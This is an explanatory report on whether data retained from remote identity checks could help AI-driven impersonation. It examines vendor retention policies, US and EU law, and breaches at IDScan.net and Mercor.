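# Identity verification data as a source for AI impersonation

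## What an identity check records, and the claim that it supplies impersonators

Know your customer (KYC) is the legal duty of banks and similar firms to establish who a customer is before and during a business relationship. Bank clerks used to do this by looking at a passport across a counter, but customers can now complete the check at home with a phone. At a minimum, software usually examines a government-issued document and compares it with a live image of the customer's face, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026). Many banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and online platforms hire a specialist company, called a verification vendor, to run the check.

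A remote identity check produces photographs, often a video and sometimes speech, and much of this stays in storage after the customer has her account. A clerk checking identity in person kept a photocopy at most. A check's verification record is everything it leaves in storage. Software that imitates faces and voices has meanwhile become easy to get, and some critics of KYC rules see the two developments as a combined problem. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that governments make people hand over the very information that security experts tell them to protect, and that AI makes doing so more dangerous. Whether he is right depends first on what a check records.

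### One account opening, step by step

The product privacy notice of Entrust (2026), a large verification vendor, is detailed enough to follow one account opening in full. Suppose a woman opens an account with an online bank that uses Entrust. She stays inside the bank's app, but Entrust supplies the screens that operate her camera.

She first photographs her driver's license. The vendor's software reads the printed text, the barcode and, if the document has one, the security chip, and looks for signs of tampering. It also checks the document against identity data that has already leaked, so the vendor evidently expects to encounter stolen documents regularly. Next she takes a selfie or records a short video of her face. The software measures the facial geometry in the selfie and the license photo and compares the measurements. (The *Biometrics Notice* from GBG, another vendor, describes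 the same comparison.) Other software judges whether a live person was in front of the camera.

While she does this, the app collects data about her phone, including readings from its motion sensors. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) explains that those readings might help detect a replaced video, because a phone in the hand moves a little during a selfie and replacing the video does not by itself reproduce the movement. The vendor may also look up her name and address with credit agencies and on sanctions lists. It then sends the bank a report with an overall result of "Clear" or "Consider", and the bank decides whether to open the account.

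The exact contents of the record depend on which services the bank has ordered. Entrust lists roughly the following.

| Step | Raw recordings | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Document photo | Image of the document; in one version also a 1.5-second video of it | Name, document number, date of birth, nationality, expiration date, barcode and chip contents |
| Selfie | Photograph of the face | Image metadata, such as traces of editing software |
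| Liveness video | Video of the face, with sound in some versions | Transcript of any speech |
| Face match | Nothing new | Face measurements from the selfie and the document; possibly a voiceprint if there is sound |
| Device and database checks | Nothing new | IP address, device identifiers, camera name, sensor readings, results from outside databases |
| Decision | Nothing new | "Clear" or "Consider", with reasons for the latter |

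Entrust states that it does not use the 1.5-second video of the document for checks, but stores it so that the bank can view it. A verification record can therefore hold more than the check needed.

The vendor then stores the record for a period that the bank largely sets, and the bank may keep its own copy. Other companies are involved too, so a customer who believes she has shown her license to one bank may have left copies with several firms. In a separate policy for users in the United States, Entrust (2025) names Amazon Web Services as its cloud storage provider, and Amazon and Microsoft as the providers that turn recorded speech into text. Where the law allows, the vendor also uses customers' data for its own purposes, such as training its fraud-detection models. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has told its customers that the vendors it uses act as data controllers, meaning that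 each decides for itself how and why it processes the data.

Some systems store less. One Login, the British government's sign-in service, does not store the selfie video, and its contractor deletes the still photograph after 30 days, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*.

### Raw recordings and templates

The photographs, video and sound in the table are raw recordings. The face measurements are a biometric template, a list of numbers that software computes from a face or voice and uses for matching. A template computed from a voice is called a voiceprint.

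*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation as a function that takes an image and returns a list of fixed length. In the paper's own system, the image is a face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, which in color comes to 37,632 values recording what the face looks like. The function reduces these to a much shorter list, which it has learned to make similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people.

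An invented example with four numbers shows how matching works. Suppose the woman's selfie gives (0.12, −0.80, 0.45, 0.31) and her license photo gives (0.15, −0.76, 0.41, 0.35). The distance between the lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is about 0.08. A stranger's photo gives (−0.52, 0.10, 0.63, −0.22), which is about 1.24 from her selfie. If the vendor accepts any distance below 0.5, she passes and the stranger fails. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but the principle is the same.

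A stolen selfie is much more useful to an impersonator than a stolen template, because it provides a face to show or animate. The template is a row of decimals, which an impersonator could try to match against other photographs or use to rebuild a rough likeness. Converting a template back into a face is hard, but anyone with the photograph and the software can recompute the template in a moment. Deleting templates while keeping photographs therefore takes almost nothing away from an impersonator.

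Yet ordinary practice looks similar. Entrust says it does not store the face measurements after a biometric check, unless the bank has ordered certain extra services, such as one that recognizes returning faces. It does keep the photographs and videos. Its policy for American users allows it to keep what it calls "Biometric Data" for up to 365 days, and photos, videos and audio for up to three years.

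A company's promise to delete "biometric data" can mislead, because it may cover only the measurements and not the images they came from. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, uses "biometric sample" for the representation that exists before any measurements are made, such as a fingerprint image, and "biometric reference" for whatever a system stores for comparison, which can be a sample or a template.

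### Liveness checks and the two ways around a camera

Matching alone cannot distinguish the woman from a good photograph of her. Vendors therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a copy, is in front of the camera or microphone. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides these checks into passive and active ones. A passive check analyzes only an image or video that the customer has already supplied. An active check requires her to do something in real time, such as blink or move her head.

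The choice between a passive and an active check affects what the vendor can store. A passive check can run on a single selfie. An active check tends to produce a video of the face moving, and some versions also record the voice. If the vendor keeps the video, it has a more detailed recording of the person than a selfie would provide. Critics think some of banks' efforts to stop impersonators may therefore give future impersonators better material.

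Attackers can get past these checks in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera a copy, such as a printed photo, a video playing on another screen, or a mask. In an injection attack, he feeds false video or audio into the checking software in place of the camera or microphone signal. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the forged content enters the system, and applies the distinction to documents as well as faces. Holding a forged license up to the phone is a presentation attack, while sending a digitally altered image of a license straight to the software is an injection attack.

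Presentation and injection attacks can both use a face swap, meaning video in which software puts one person's face on another person's moving head, or a genuine, unaltered video of the victim. The distinction between the two attacks matters to defenders because liveness checks work against many presentation attacks but may fail when injected video convincingly mimics live behavior, according to *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025). The vendor then has to determine whether the signal came from a real camera.

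Persona (2026), another verification vendor, reports from its analysis of fraudulent selfies that most attempts were fairly simple presentation attacks, and that attackers who used injection were more likely to inject videos of real people than AI-made selfies. A vendor can presumably count only the fraud it recognizes, so this comparison may miss the best fakes. Still, it suggests that a stolen liveness video could be useful to a criminal unaltered, without the cloning step that critics describe. But the recording is fixed, so it fails if the app asks for a turn to the left and the victim turned right. The attacker then needs a face whose movements he can control.

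### Three frauds with different needs

"Impersonation" covers at least three crimes, and a verification record does not help equally with each.

The first is opening an account in the victim's name. Amada and colleagues assume an attacker who has acquired a document bearing the victim's photograph and who generates a moving face from that photograph. The match succeeds because the attacker supplies both images, and both come from the same picture. The attacker can then borrow in the victim's name, or use the account as a mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on. A verification record is more useful for this fraud than for the others because one file holds the victim's document, face and personal details.

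Taking over an existing account is harder because the bank already holds an image or template of its customer, and the attacker has to match it. He must also find out which bank the victim uses and get as far as the face or voice check, which may mean stealing a password or pretending to have lost one. The Biometrics Institute (2026) places such attacks at login, account recovery and account opening. A record stolen from the victim's own bank would be especially useful to the attacker, because it shows where she has an account and may contain the image he has to match.

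A call that deceives a person may involve no identity software. For example, an employee might send a payment to a caller who sounds like the chief executive, or a parent might believe they are hearing their frightened child. The attacker needs a voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice) or a face swap of somebody the target trusts, and must know enough about both people to make the call plausible. A bank's archive is a less obvious source for this because it records customers individually, without showing who would send money to whom, and because company executives often have hours of public speech online.

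### The claim as five links

Put precisely, the claim that identity checks supply impersonators is a chain of five statements, and all of them have to be true.

1. Banks and vendors keep the raw recordings after the check is over.
2. The recordings leak to criminals.
3. The recordings are good enough to clone a face or voice from.
4. Attackers use them.
5. Attackers could not get equal material as easily elsewhere.

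The privacy notices are partial evidence that firms keep recordings, for periods that vary considerably. Identity documents do leak from vendors, since IDScan.net has confirmed a breach of its customers' cloud accounts (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). But license scans, face videos and voice recordings are different kinds of data, so a leak of one is little evidence that the others have leaked. A leak also does not prove that criminals have used the data, since they can possess millions of files and open very few.

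The fifth link determines how much harm the archives themselves cause. Suppose that 100 fraudsters open accounts with faces from a leaked archive. If 90 of them would have managed just as well with photographs from social networks, the archive caused only the other 10 frauds, which deleting it beforehand would have prevented.

Impersonators also have other sources of material. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues note that attackers often make their fake face videos from publicly available images. NIST's table of threats to identity checks includes an attacker who poses as a possible employer and persuades an applicant to send identity documents. The World Economic Forum describes attackers who use AI-generated documents, in which case there may be no real victim whose recordings they would need to steal.

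As cloning improves, leaked selfies become easier to use for impersonation but less necessary. Rantahalvari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single photograph could be enough to generate an animated face. If one photograph is enough, nearly any leaked selfie is good enough to clone from, but so is a wedding picture on a public page. The archives of identity checks would matter most if cloning needed material that people seldom publish, such as a well-lit face turning slowly from side to side.

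What counts as "equal material" also depends on the fraud. An attacker who wants to open an account needs a license number, date of birth and home address that belong to the same person as the face, and a wedding picture provides none of these. The fair comparison in that case is between the stolen file and the effort of gathering the same details from several places. For a caller who needs only a voice, it is between the stolen audio and whatever the victim has said in public, which can range from nothing to a great deal.

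## How long verification records are kept, and why

The claim depends first on banks and vendors keeping the raw recordings after the check. Many do, often for up to three years and sometimes with no fixed end date. In the United States, the law explains less of this than critics such as Geudens suggest when they blame governments. The federal rule requires banks to keep a customer's details for years, but not her selfie or liveness video. Companies seem to keep the recordings mainly because that is the vendors' default setting and because they find later uses for them.

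### What anti-money-laundering law requires

*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. For an American, the identification number is a taxpayer number. The bank must then verify the customer's identity using documents, other means such as comparing her details with a credit agency's file, or both. A bank can therefore comply without seeing a picture of her.

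The rule sets two retention periods:

- The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. For a credit card, the five years can also start when the account becomes dormant.
- It must keep a description of any document it relied on for five years after making the record. The description covers the type of document, its number, where it was issued, and any dates of issue and expiration. The same period applies to a description of any other checks and their results, and of how the bank resolved any serious discrepancy.

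A line of text is enough to describe a driver's license. The required records do not include an image of the license, a selfie, a liveness video or a template. The provision that comes closest to covering a face match requires a description of other checks and their results, and a note that the match passed would probably satisfy it.

Banks still have reasons to be cautious. The rule's recordkeeping paragraph begins by requiring a record of "all information obtained" under the identification procedures, then lists the minimum contents. A compliance department could read that phrase broadly, although the five-year periods apply only to the listed items. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of a manual from the council of federal banking regulators, also directs examiners to assess whether a bank's program meets the rule, and an image of a customer's license is simple proof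 that someone looked at it.

In *Your regulation-compliant KYC is not enough to protect customer data*, Bulatov argues that regulators demand records so they can trace and reconstruct what happened, and that this doesn't have to mean storing raw copies of documents. The argument suits his business, since he is chief technology officer of a company that sells software for checking documents on the customer's own device, but the American text supports him on this point.

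Some other jurisdictions require firms to keep more. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) requires firms to keep copies of the documents and information they gather about a customer. That covers an image of her license and may well cover a selfie. India and Germany let banks identify customers over a live video call only if they record it. The recording captures the customer's face and voice, and a bank that deleted it straight after the call would break the rules.

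### Duties to delete

The best-known American requirement to delete biometric data comes from the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which also lets individuals sue over how their data is handled. According to the retention schedule of Veriff, a verification vendor, the law requires a company to destroy the data once the initial purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

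Texas sets a shorter deadline with a wider exception. According to IDScan.net's *Biometric Data Policy* (2026), a company must destroy a biometric identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than one year after the purpose for collecting it expires. If the company used the identifier in connection with a document that another law requires it to keep for longer, the year starts when that requirement ends.

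Both limits depend on what a company counts as its purpose. If the purpose is to compare one selfie with one license, the company has satisfied it within minutes, and the three-year limit in the Illinois law never applies. A purpose such as fraud prevention has no obvious end. IDScan.net promises to destroy biometric data once the initial purposes are satisfied, but it also uses the data for research and product development, which seem to have no clear end either.

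These laws also leave out most of what an impersonator would want. Craig Keefner is an analyst at The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell ID scanners and identity checks. He told Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, that the Texas deadline and a looser standard in Washington State cover identifiers such as face geometry but not a photograph of a license. He also said that Illinois makes cannabis dispensaries scan every customer's ID electronically but sets no retention period for the image. He named an Arizona law on adult websites as one of the few that forbid keeping such images.

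The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers photographs and videos as well as templates, but it sets no specific number of years for keeping them. Its principle of storage limitation allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, and one such purpose is complying with an anti-money-laundering law. Under its *Biometrics Policy* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken asks customers in the United States and Canada for consent before it collects biometric data, while in the EU and the United Kingdom it relies on its legal obligation to identify them. A European firm would need separate justifications for performing a face match and for keeping the video afterwards, because a duty to do the first does not necessarily include a duty to do the second.

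### One customer under both duties

Suppose the woman from the earlier example lives in Illinois. She opens her bank account on March 1, 2026, never deals with the verification vendor again, and closes the account on March 1, 2034. Suppose also that the vendor's only purpose was that one check and that BIPA covers the vendor (the law exempts many financial institutions). The table also shows the deadline that would apply if she lived in Texas.

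| Part of the record | Bank must keep it until | Biometric law requires deletion by |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address, identification number | March 1, 2039 | No deadline |
| Description of the license, and of other checks and their results | March 1, 2031 | No deadline |
| Face template | No duty to keep | Illinois: as soon as the check is over. Texas: March 1, 2027, at the latest |
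| Image of the license | No duty to keep | No deadline |
| Selfie and liveness video | No duty to keep | No deadline |

The two kinds of duty hardly conflict in this case, because they apply to different parts of the record. The bank has to keep text for up to 13 years after she opened the account, and the vendor has to destroy a list of numbers. Neither duty determines whether the pictures and the video are kept or destroyed.

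If the vendor had a continuing purpose, such as recognizing her face at later logins, Illinois would allow it to keep the template until March 1, 2029. In Texas, the bank might argue that it used the template in connection with a document it must keep by law. The federal rule weakens that argument because it requires a description of the license, not the license itself.

Kraken's policy is an example of how a company can write itself an exception where it thinks the duties might conflict. Kraken promises to destroy biometric data once the purpose is satisfied or within three years of the customer's last interaction, whichever comes first. However, it can keep the data longer where account security or regulatory compliance requires it, with the customer's consent "where appropriate". The promise may also cover only the measurements taken from a selfie, and not the selfie itself.

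### Who chooses the period

Under most vendors' terms, the client (the bank or exchange) chooses how long to keep a record, and the vendor sets a maximum or a default. The customer usually has no say.

Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers personal data it handles on other companies' instructions, is typical. For identity checks, Persona keeps personal data as its clients instruct, and destroys face measurements when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona. For age checks, it deletes everything by default as soon as it has a result. It could presumably delete identity-check data just as quickly, although a bank has more reason to want the evidence. Persona handles data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the US law on financial privacy, under a separate notice, so this policy is better evidence about its other clients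 than about its banks.

ID.me verifies people for government agencies, and how long it keeps their biometric information can depend on the agency. According to Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database*, some agencies require ID.me to delete this information within 24 hours of a successful check, while the company's own limit for others is 36 months. The Internal Revenue Service has proposed moving toward the longer limit.

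Jumio leaves less of the decision about retention to its clients (Jumio, 2026). Its notice generally describes Jumio as a data controller, though it acts as a processor for certain clients, including some in Europe. As a controller, it destroys biometric data within three years of receiving the images the data came from. It sets no fixed period for the images themselves, which it keeps for as long as its purposes, its legal duties or possible lawsuits require. Coinbase lists Jumio among the vendors it may use, so a Coinbase customer has to read Jumio's notice as well to learn what happens to her selfie.

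The written policies of four vendors compare as follows.

| Vendor | Who sets the period | Templates | Photos, video and sound | Use for training or development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust (US users) | Client, up to Entrust's maximum | Up to 365 days | Up to three years | Trains models where the law allows |
| Jumio (as controller) | Jumio | Up to three years | No fixed period | Uses machine learning to improve its services |
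| Persona (as processor) | Client | Until the check is complete, or up to three years after the last interaction | As the client instructs | No training |
| Veriff (enterprise plans) | Veriff's default, which the client can change | 90 days, then three years in an archive | Same as templates | May keep data for service development |

Three years is a common retention period in these policies and in those of Kraken and ID.me. It probably comes from the Illinois law, which Veriff cites as its reason for capping the storage of face templates. If so, companies have taken the law's maximum period for templates and made it their usual period for photographs and videos, which the law may not have required them to delete at all. For some records, this may be better than keeping them indefinitely. It also means that a three-year period is weak evidence that anybody needed the recording for that long.

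ID.me told a Montana legislative committee that its contract there followed a federal guideline on electronic authentication, which required it to keep records for seven and a half years. An Illinois hospital worker later sued over that period. According to *Class Action Claims Biometric Identification Vendor ID.me’s Data Policy Violates Illinois Law*, she alleged that the company's policy had allowed storage for up to seven and a half years and that ID.me added Illinois-specific language only in March 2021. The company's current limit is less than half as long. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, but a government guideline had evidently lengthened retention before the company was challenged under privacy law.

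Some vendors keep much less. Intellicheck's *Biometric Information Policy* provides for immediate deletion of the face scan and the matching score, but doesn't cover the face image itself. Yoti deletes the image as soon as the identity check is finished, unless the client asks for storage of up to three years. Vendors usually delete biometric identifiers before the photographs they came from. For background screening, Authenticate's *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* requires the company to destroy the identifiers within 7 days of completing a report and the source photographs within 60 days.

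### Keeping everything by default

Plaid, which sells identity checks to financial apps, stores the data by default for as long as the app remains a client (Plaid, 2026). A person could close her account with the app after a month, and Plaid could still hold her data years later because the app was still a client. The client can set a shorter period or delete individual records, but the default applies unless someone there decides to do so.

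By default, IDScan.net, whose breach Smalley reported, sets new accounts to collect everything and retain all records in the company's cloud, according to its help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* The data can include high-resolution scans of both sides of the ID, the cropped portrait and a live webcam photo. Clients can choose automatic deletion after periods from eight hours to one year. An older help page, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, describes the same default for earlier versions of the software.

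The price of changing it is less clear. Krebs reported on December 2, 2026, that clients on the cheapest plan could not limit retention. According to the current help page, they can delete all records after a set period, but only clients on the two most expensive plans can purge personal details and keep the rest. Either the company has changed its terms or its earlier documentation was unclear. A small client that wants visitor statistics without storing licenses still has to pay more.

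The same page describes one exception, for US military IDs. Federal law restricts copying them, and the software automatically deletes images of them unless the client turns that setting off. Ordinary driver's licenses don't have this protection.

IDScan.net leaves legal responsibility with the client, which confirms in the *Data Processing Addendum* that it has complied with all applicable biometric privacy laws, including any rules on retention and destruction. A bar or car dealer that accepts the default retention policy could therefore be answerable for it without having consciously chosen it.

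In September 2026, Keefner's group reviewed the published policies of 26 vendors whose products read or verify IDs at kiosks, counters and check-in desks. Ten of them (38%) published nothing about how long they retain ID images. Keefner told Krebs that the industry treats a scan as something to archive, when it could use the scan briefly to make a yes-or-no decision. The review also found that some vendors offer modes that store nothing, but often bury them in documentation or reserve them for higher-tier plans.

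The ten vendors that publish nothing may still delete records quickly, so they are evidence of secrecy more than of long storage. The review also covers only in-person scanning, and a bank that checks customers through an app may buy from different companies and negotiate its own terms. The Kiosk Manufacturer Association has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells its report on vendor risk and data retention for $99 on its *Research and Market Reports* page. Even so, a customer at one of those counters has little chance of learning how long her license will be stored. In November 2026 a bipartisan group of US lawmakers wrote to IDScan.net, Persona, ID.me and two other companies, asking about retention and urging them to limit it.

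### What companies do with old recordings

Companies keep some verification records deliberately, and one reason is to have proof of the check. Jumio stores biometric data partly for "long-term proof of inspection" of the customer's ID. Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers services where Persona decides how to use the data, allows it to keep some personal data to resolve disputes. If a customer later denies having opened a bank account and taken out a loan, a video of her holding still for the camera is much better evidence than a line reading "match passed". The bank cannot predict which customers will dispute an account, so it keeps every customer's video.

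Fraud detection is a second reason, and perhaps the strongest. A criminal who opens ten accounts under ten names may use the same face each time, and a vendor can notice this only if it has kept data from the earlier attempts. Entrust offers a service that compares each new face with those from the same client's previous checks. Jumio compares new information with what it has already collected about the same person or other people. Veriff offers a block list that keeps faces for three years.

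In principle, a template is enough for this kind of search. But a template works only with software that computes comparable lists of numbers, so a vendor that replaces its matching software may want to have kept the old photographs, which are the more dangerous part of the record, to compute new templates. Jumio reserves the right in its notice to "regenerate" biometric data, which requires an image.

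Third, recordings are useful for building products. Entrust's model training is meant to help its systems recognize new kinds of attack and new versions of IDs, and to reduce bias between groups of people. It also uses customers' data to train human analysts. These uses could make future checks better at stopping impersonators. But Persona rules out using personal data from its clients' checks for any AI or model training, so a large vendor can evidently do business without training on such data.

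Training also weakens the client's control over retention. A bank's retention period binds Entrust only when Entrust is acting for the bank. When Entrust develops its own technology, it is a data controller and keeps data for as long as that purpose requires, within any legal maximum and, for users in the United States, its own three-year limit on recordings. Veriff states more explicitly that, where the law allows, it may keep data for its own purposes regardless of the client's schedule. If a bank orders deletion after 30 days, the vendor may therefore still keep images of its customers' faces for longer for its own purposes.

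Shortening the retention period may also leave existing records in place. At Veriff, a change to the default normally applies only to new checks, so a bank that shortened its period today would still have its old records unless it made a separate request. IDScan.net also gives clients a commercial reason to keep data from scanned IDs, saying on its help page that the data can be valuable for retail and marketing analysis.

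Refusing consent does not always prevent storage. If a user in the United States declines to let Entrust process her biometric data, the company does not compute a template or verify her identity, so she ends up without an account. But it still keeps any photos, videos and audio she has already submitted, as the client instructs, for up to three years.

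## What breaches of verification data have exposed

The longer a company keeps verification records, the more a thief can take in a single breach. Since 2024, several identity verification companies have reported intrusions or exposures, mostly involving personal details and pictures of documents. In the best-documented case, thieves openly offered licenses stolen from IDScan.net for sale. There is no known confirmed case of a bank or verification vendor losing liveness videos. In the nearest example, thieves say they took both video interviews and passports from Mercor, a recruiting company.

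### How a reporter traced the Nexus licenses

On August 31, 2026, a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a new service advertised on a Russian cybercrime forum. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day that Nexus offered scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. The service also listed more than 10 million identification cards, more than three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards, some of them for marijuana dispensaries. The seller offered Krebs's own driver's license as a free sample.

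The seller probably did not exaggerate the total number of records, though sellers of stolen data often do. A search with no terms returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records, which is close to the advertised total.

The seller said only that the images came from "a major identity verification company". Krebs worked out which one from the timestamps in the image file names. The file name for his own license had a date in June 2025, when he had flown to a family funeral. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licenses, and found nine. All nine people had been traveling on or very near the dates in their file names.

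He first suspected airports, but he had shown a passport at airport security that day. One of the nine had not flown recently and was renting a car from Hertz. Two others, both federal employees, had used other identification at the airport and shown their licenses later that day when they picked up cars from Hertz. The timestamps on his license and his mother's were a few seconds apart, and they had handed their licenses to the Hertz clerk together.

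But Hertz could not be the whole explanation. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher whose license was also for sale, had not rented a car on the trip that matched his timestamp, but he had visited Planet13, a Las Vegas dispensary that scanned his license at the door. IDScan.net named Hertz as a client on its website and had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet13 in 2022. Its documentation also describes scanning IDs in infrared and ultraviolet light, and Krebs's record included both kinds of image.

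The FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation on September 1, and Nexus went offline shortly after the story appeared. eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver’s License Breach* notes that the thieves could still keep copies or share them privately.

According to Smalley, IDScan.net posted a notice on September 4 confirming a breach but told search engines not to list the page. The company also said that "full access to the information required payment", which offers little reassurance because the site was selling stolen licenses.

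### How long the thieves had access

The company's current notice, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), says that the access lasted from April 4 to September 2, 2026, and that the breach affected only VeriScan, the platform on which clients scan and store visitors' IDs. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that the company gave April 1 as the starting date in a filing with the Illinois attorney general. The seller on Nexus claimed to have been copying new data for "over a year".

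The timestamp on Krebs's license records when the clerk scanned it, so it does not confirm the seller's account, even though it is about ten months earlier than April 4. IDScan.net kept every scan by default, and an intruder who arrived in April 2026 could have found the June 2025 scan still in storage.

The growth of the listing doesn't settle the matter either. Krebs on Security noted that the number of licenses on Nexus rose by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours. At that rate, the seller would have needed about 380 days to collect 153 million, which fits the claim of more than a year. In the company's window of 151 days, the seller would have collected only about 60 million new scans, and the other 93 million would have had to come from the archive. That is quite possible, and one day's increase is a poor basis for an estimate.

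By either account, the company failed to notice the breach for at least five months. It told Illinois that it learned of the breach around September 1 from outside sources, including the FBI. It has since restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the interfaces through which other software requests data. Whittaker thinks this may be a clue to how the thieves copied so much.

A shorter retention period would have given only partial protection. If VeriScan had deleted every scan after 30 days, an intruder arriving on April 4 could not have reached Krebs's scan from the previous June. But he could still have copied each new scan as it came in, and IDScan.net's systems perform more than 21 million verifications a month. People whose IDs were scanned during the intrusion would have been safer if the client had checked their licenses without storing copies.

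### How many people were affected

IDScan.net gave Illinois a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) later reported that the figure in a breach filing was 13 million, less than a tenth of the number of licenses that Nexus advertised.

The figures may differ because Nexus counted scans and the company counted people. For both to be right, each person would have to appear about 10 to 12 times on average. That is plausible for people who visit a dispensary every week, but less so for those who rent a car once a year.

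The other explanation is that the company's estimate is too low. Whittaker notes that IDScan.net did not explain how it reached the number, or whether it has logs that would let it count. The company also says it has not seen all of the stolen data.

Krebs's search for his friends and relatives gives a rough test of the 15 million figure. The United States has about 235 million licensed drivers, so a collection of 15 million would include about one in 16. Krebs searched for a dozen or so people and should have found about one, but he found nine. His friends and relatives are not a random sample, since some of them travel together and several rent from the same company. Even so, nine is so many that the true number is probably higher than 15 million.

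### What the stolen records contained

Krebs's record held six images of his license, showing the front and back in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Not every record was as complete, and some had no pictures. The infrared and ultraviolet images show security features that document readers detect but the eye cannot see. According to Krebs, experts warned that a forger could use a set of such images to make licenses that pass automated checks.

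This would mainly help someone who presents a forged card at a counter. Customers who open a bank account from home photograph their license with a phone, and an ordinary phone picture does not capture the ultraviolet features. The plain image and the details printed on the license are more useful for impersonating someone that way.

Nobody has shown that the collection included selfies or liveness videos. The seller promised "customer photos" where available, which could mean portraits cropped from licenses or webcam photos taken at the counter. VeriScan's visitor profiles can also contain a history of visits, according to Botcrawl's *IDScan Data Breach May Expose 153 Million Driver’s Licenses*. The records outsiders have examined contained documents and timestamps, and there is no evidence that the thieves took everything in the profiles.

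One expert told Whittaker that the license database was probably the largest database of facial images ever breached. But a license has only one small, posed portrait, often several years old, while a liveness video shows the face moving.

The company's notice lists names, contact information, dates of birth and the numbers of licenses, passports and other documents. It does not mention images, although Krebs had published a picture of a Nexus license record four weeks before the latest update. This may be because American laws on breach notices are written largely around names and document numbers. A company can lose pictures without mentioning them in its notice, so the absence of video from other companies' notices is only weak evidence that no video leaked.

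IDScan.net says it is not aware of any misuse of the data. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera who found his own license in Nexus, was more worried. He told Krebs that people commonly use licenses as proof of identity when they apply for credit. He also worried about people hiding from a violent partner or living in witness protection. They can change their names, but anyone with face-matching software could compare an old license portrait with new photographs.

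Former clients of IDScan.net may also have reason to worry. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan.net still listed as a client, told Krebs that it had not used VeriScan since February 2025 and had not authorized IDScan.net to retain data from its accounts. IDScan.net told Caesars that the incident should not affect it. Other former clients would need to know whether IDScan.net deleted their visitors' scans when the contract ended.

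### The letter from Congress

In a letter dated November 23, 2026, six members of Congress urged identity verification companies to limit data retention, look for weaknesses in their own systems and adopt "zero-trust" designs, in which a system checks every request for data, even one from inside the company's network. The letter went to IDScan.net, Clear Secure, Intellicheck, ID.me and Persona. The signers included Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican.

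The lawmakers were concerned about fraud, but they also warned that foreign adversaries can increasingly infer how Americans behave from commercial data linked to government credentials (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The collection included scans belonging to high-ranking military and intelligence officials. A foreign intelligence service could also use the timestamps that led Krebs to the source to learn when an official had rented a car.

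The lawmakers also told IDScan.net's chief executive that criminals could use AI to exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Neither Smalley nor Krebs mentions a warning in the letter about cloned faces or voices. The emphasis on break-ins seems sensible, given that the known contents of the breach were documents.

The scale of the business may explain some of the concern. Craig Keefner, the industry analyst who criticized the sector's habit of archiving scans, said IDScan.net had roughly 120 employees worldwide and handled scans from about 30,000 locations.

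### Mercor: interviews and passports together

Mercor recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to produce training data for AI companies. Its software interviews candidates on video. Its archive is the closest known parallel to a bank's file from a spoken liveness check, because it seems to have held a person's moving face, voice and identity document in one place. However, Mercor is not a bank's vendor, and no KYC rule required the recordings.

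The attack began in late March 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in the tool that collected login credentials from companies using it. Programmers removed the code within hours of discovering it, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that the intruders then got into Mercor using a compromised credential for its private network. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had the data.

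Mercor has confirmed fairly little. It told Nolan in April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, Mercor told its contractors that the investigation was complete and that the incident had affected their personal information. On its website, it said that the incident had affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports the website notice, mentions no confirmation that the thieves took interview videos. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims.

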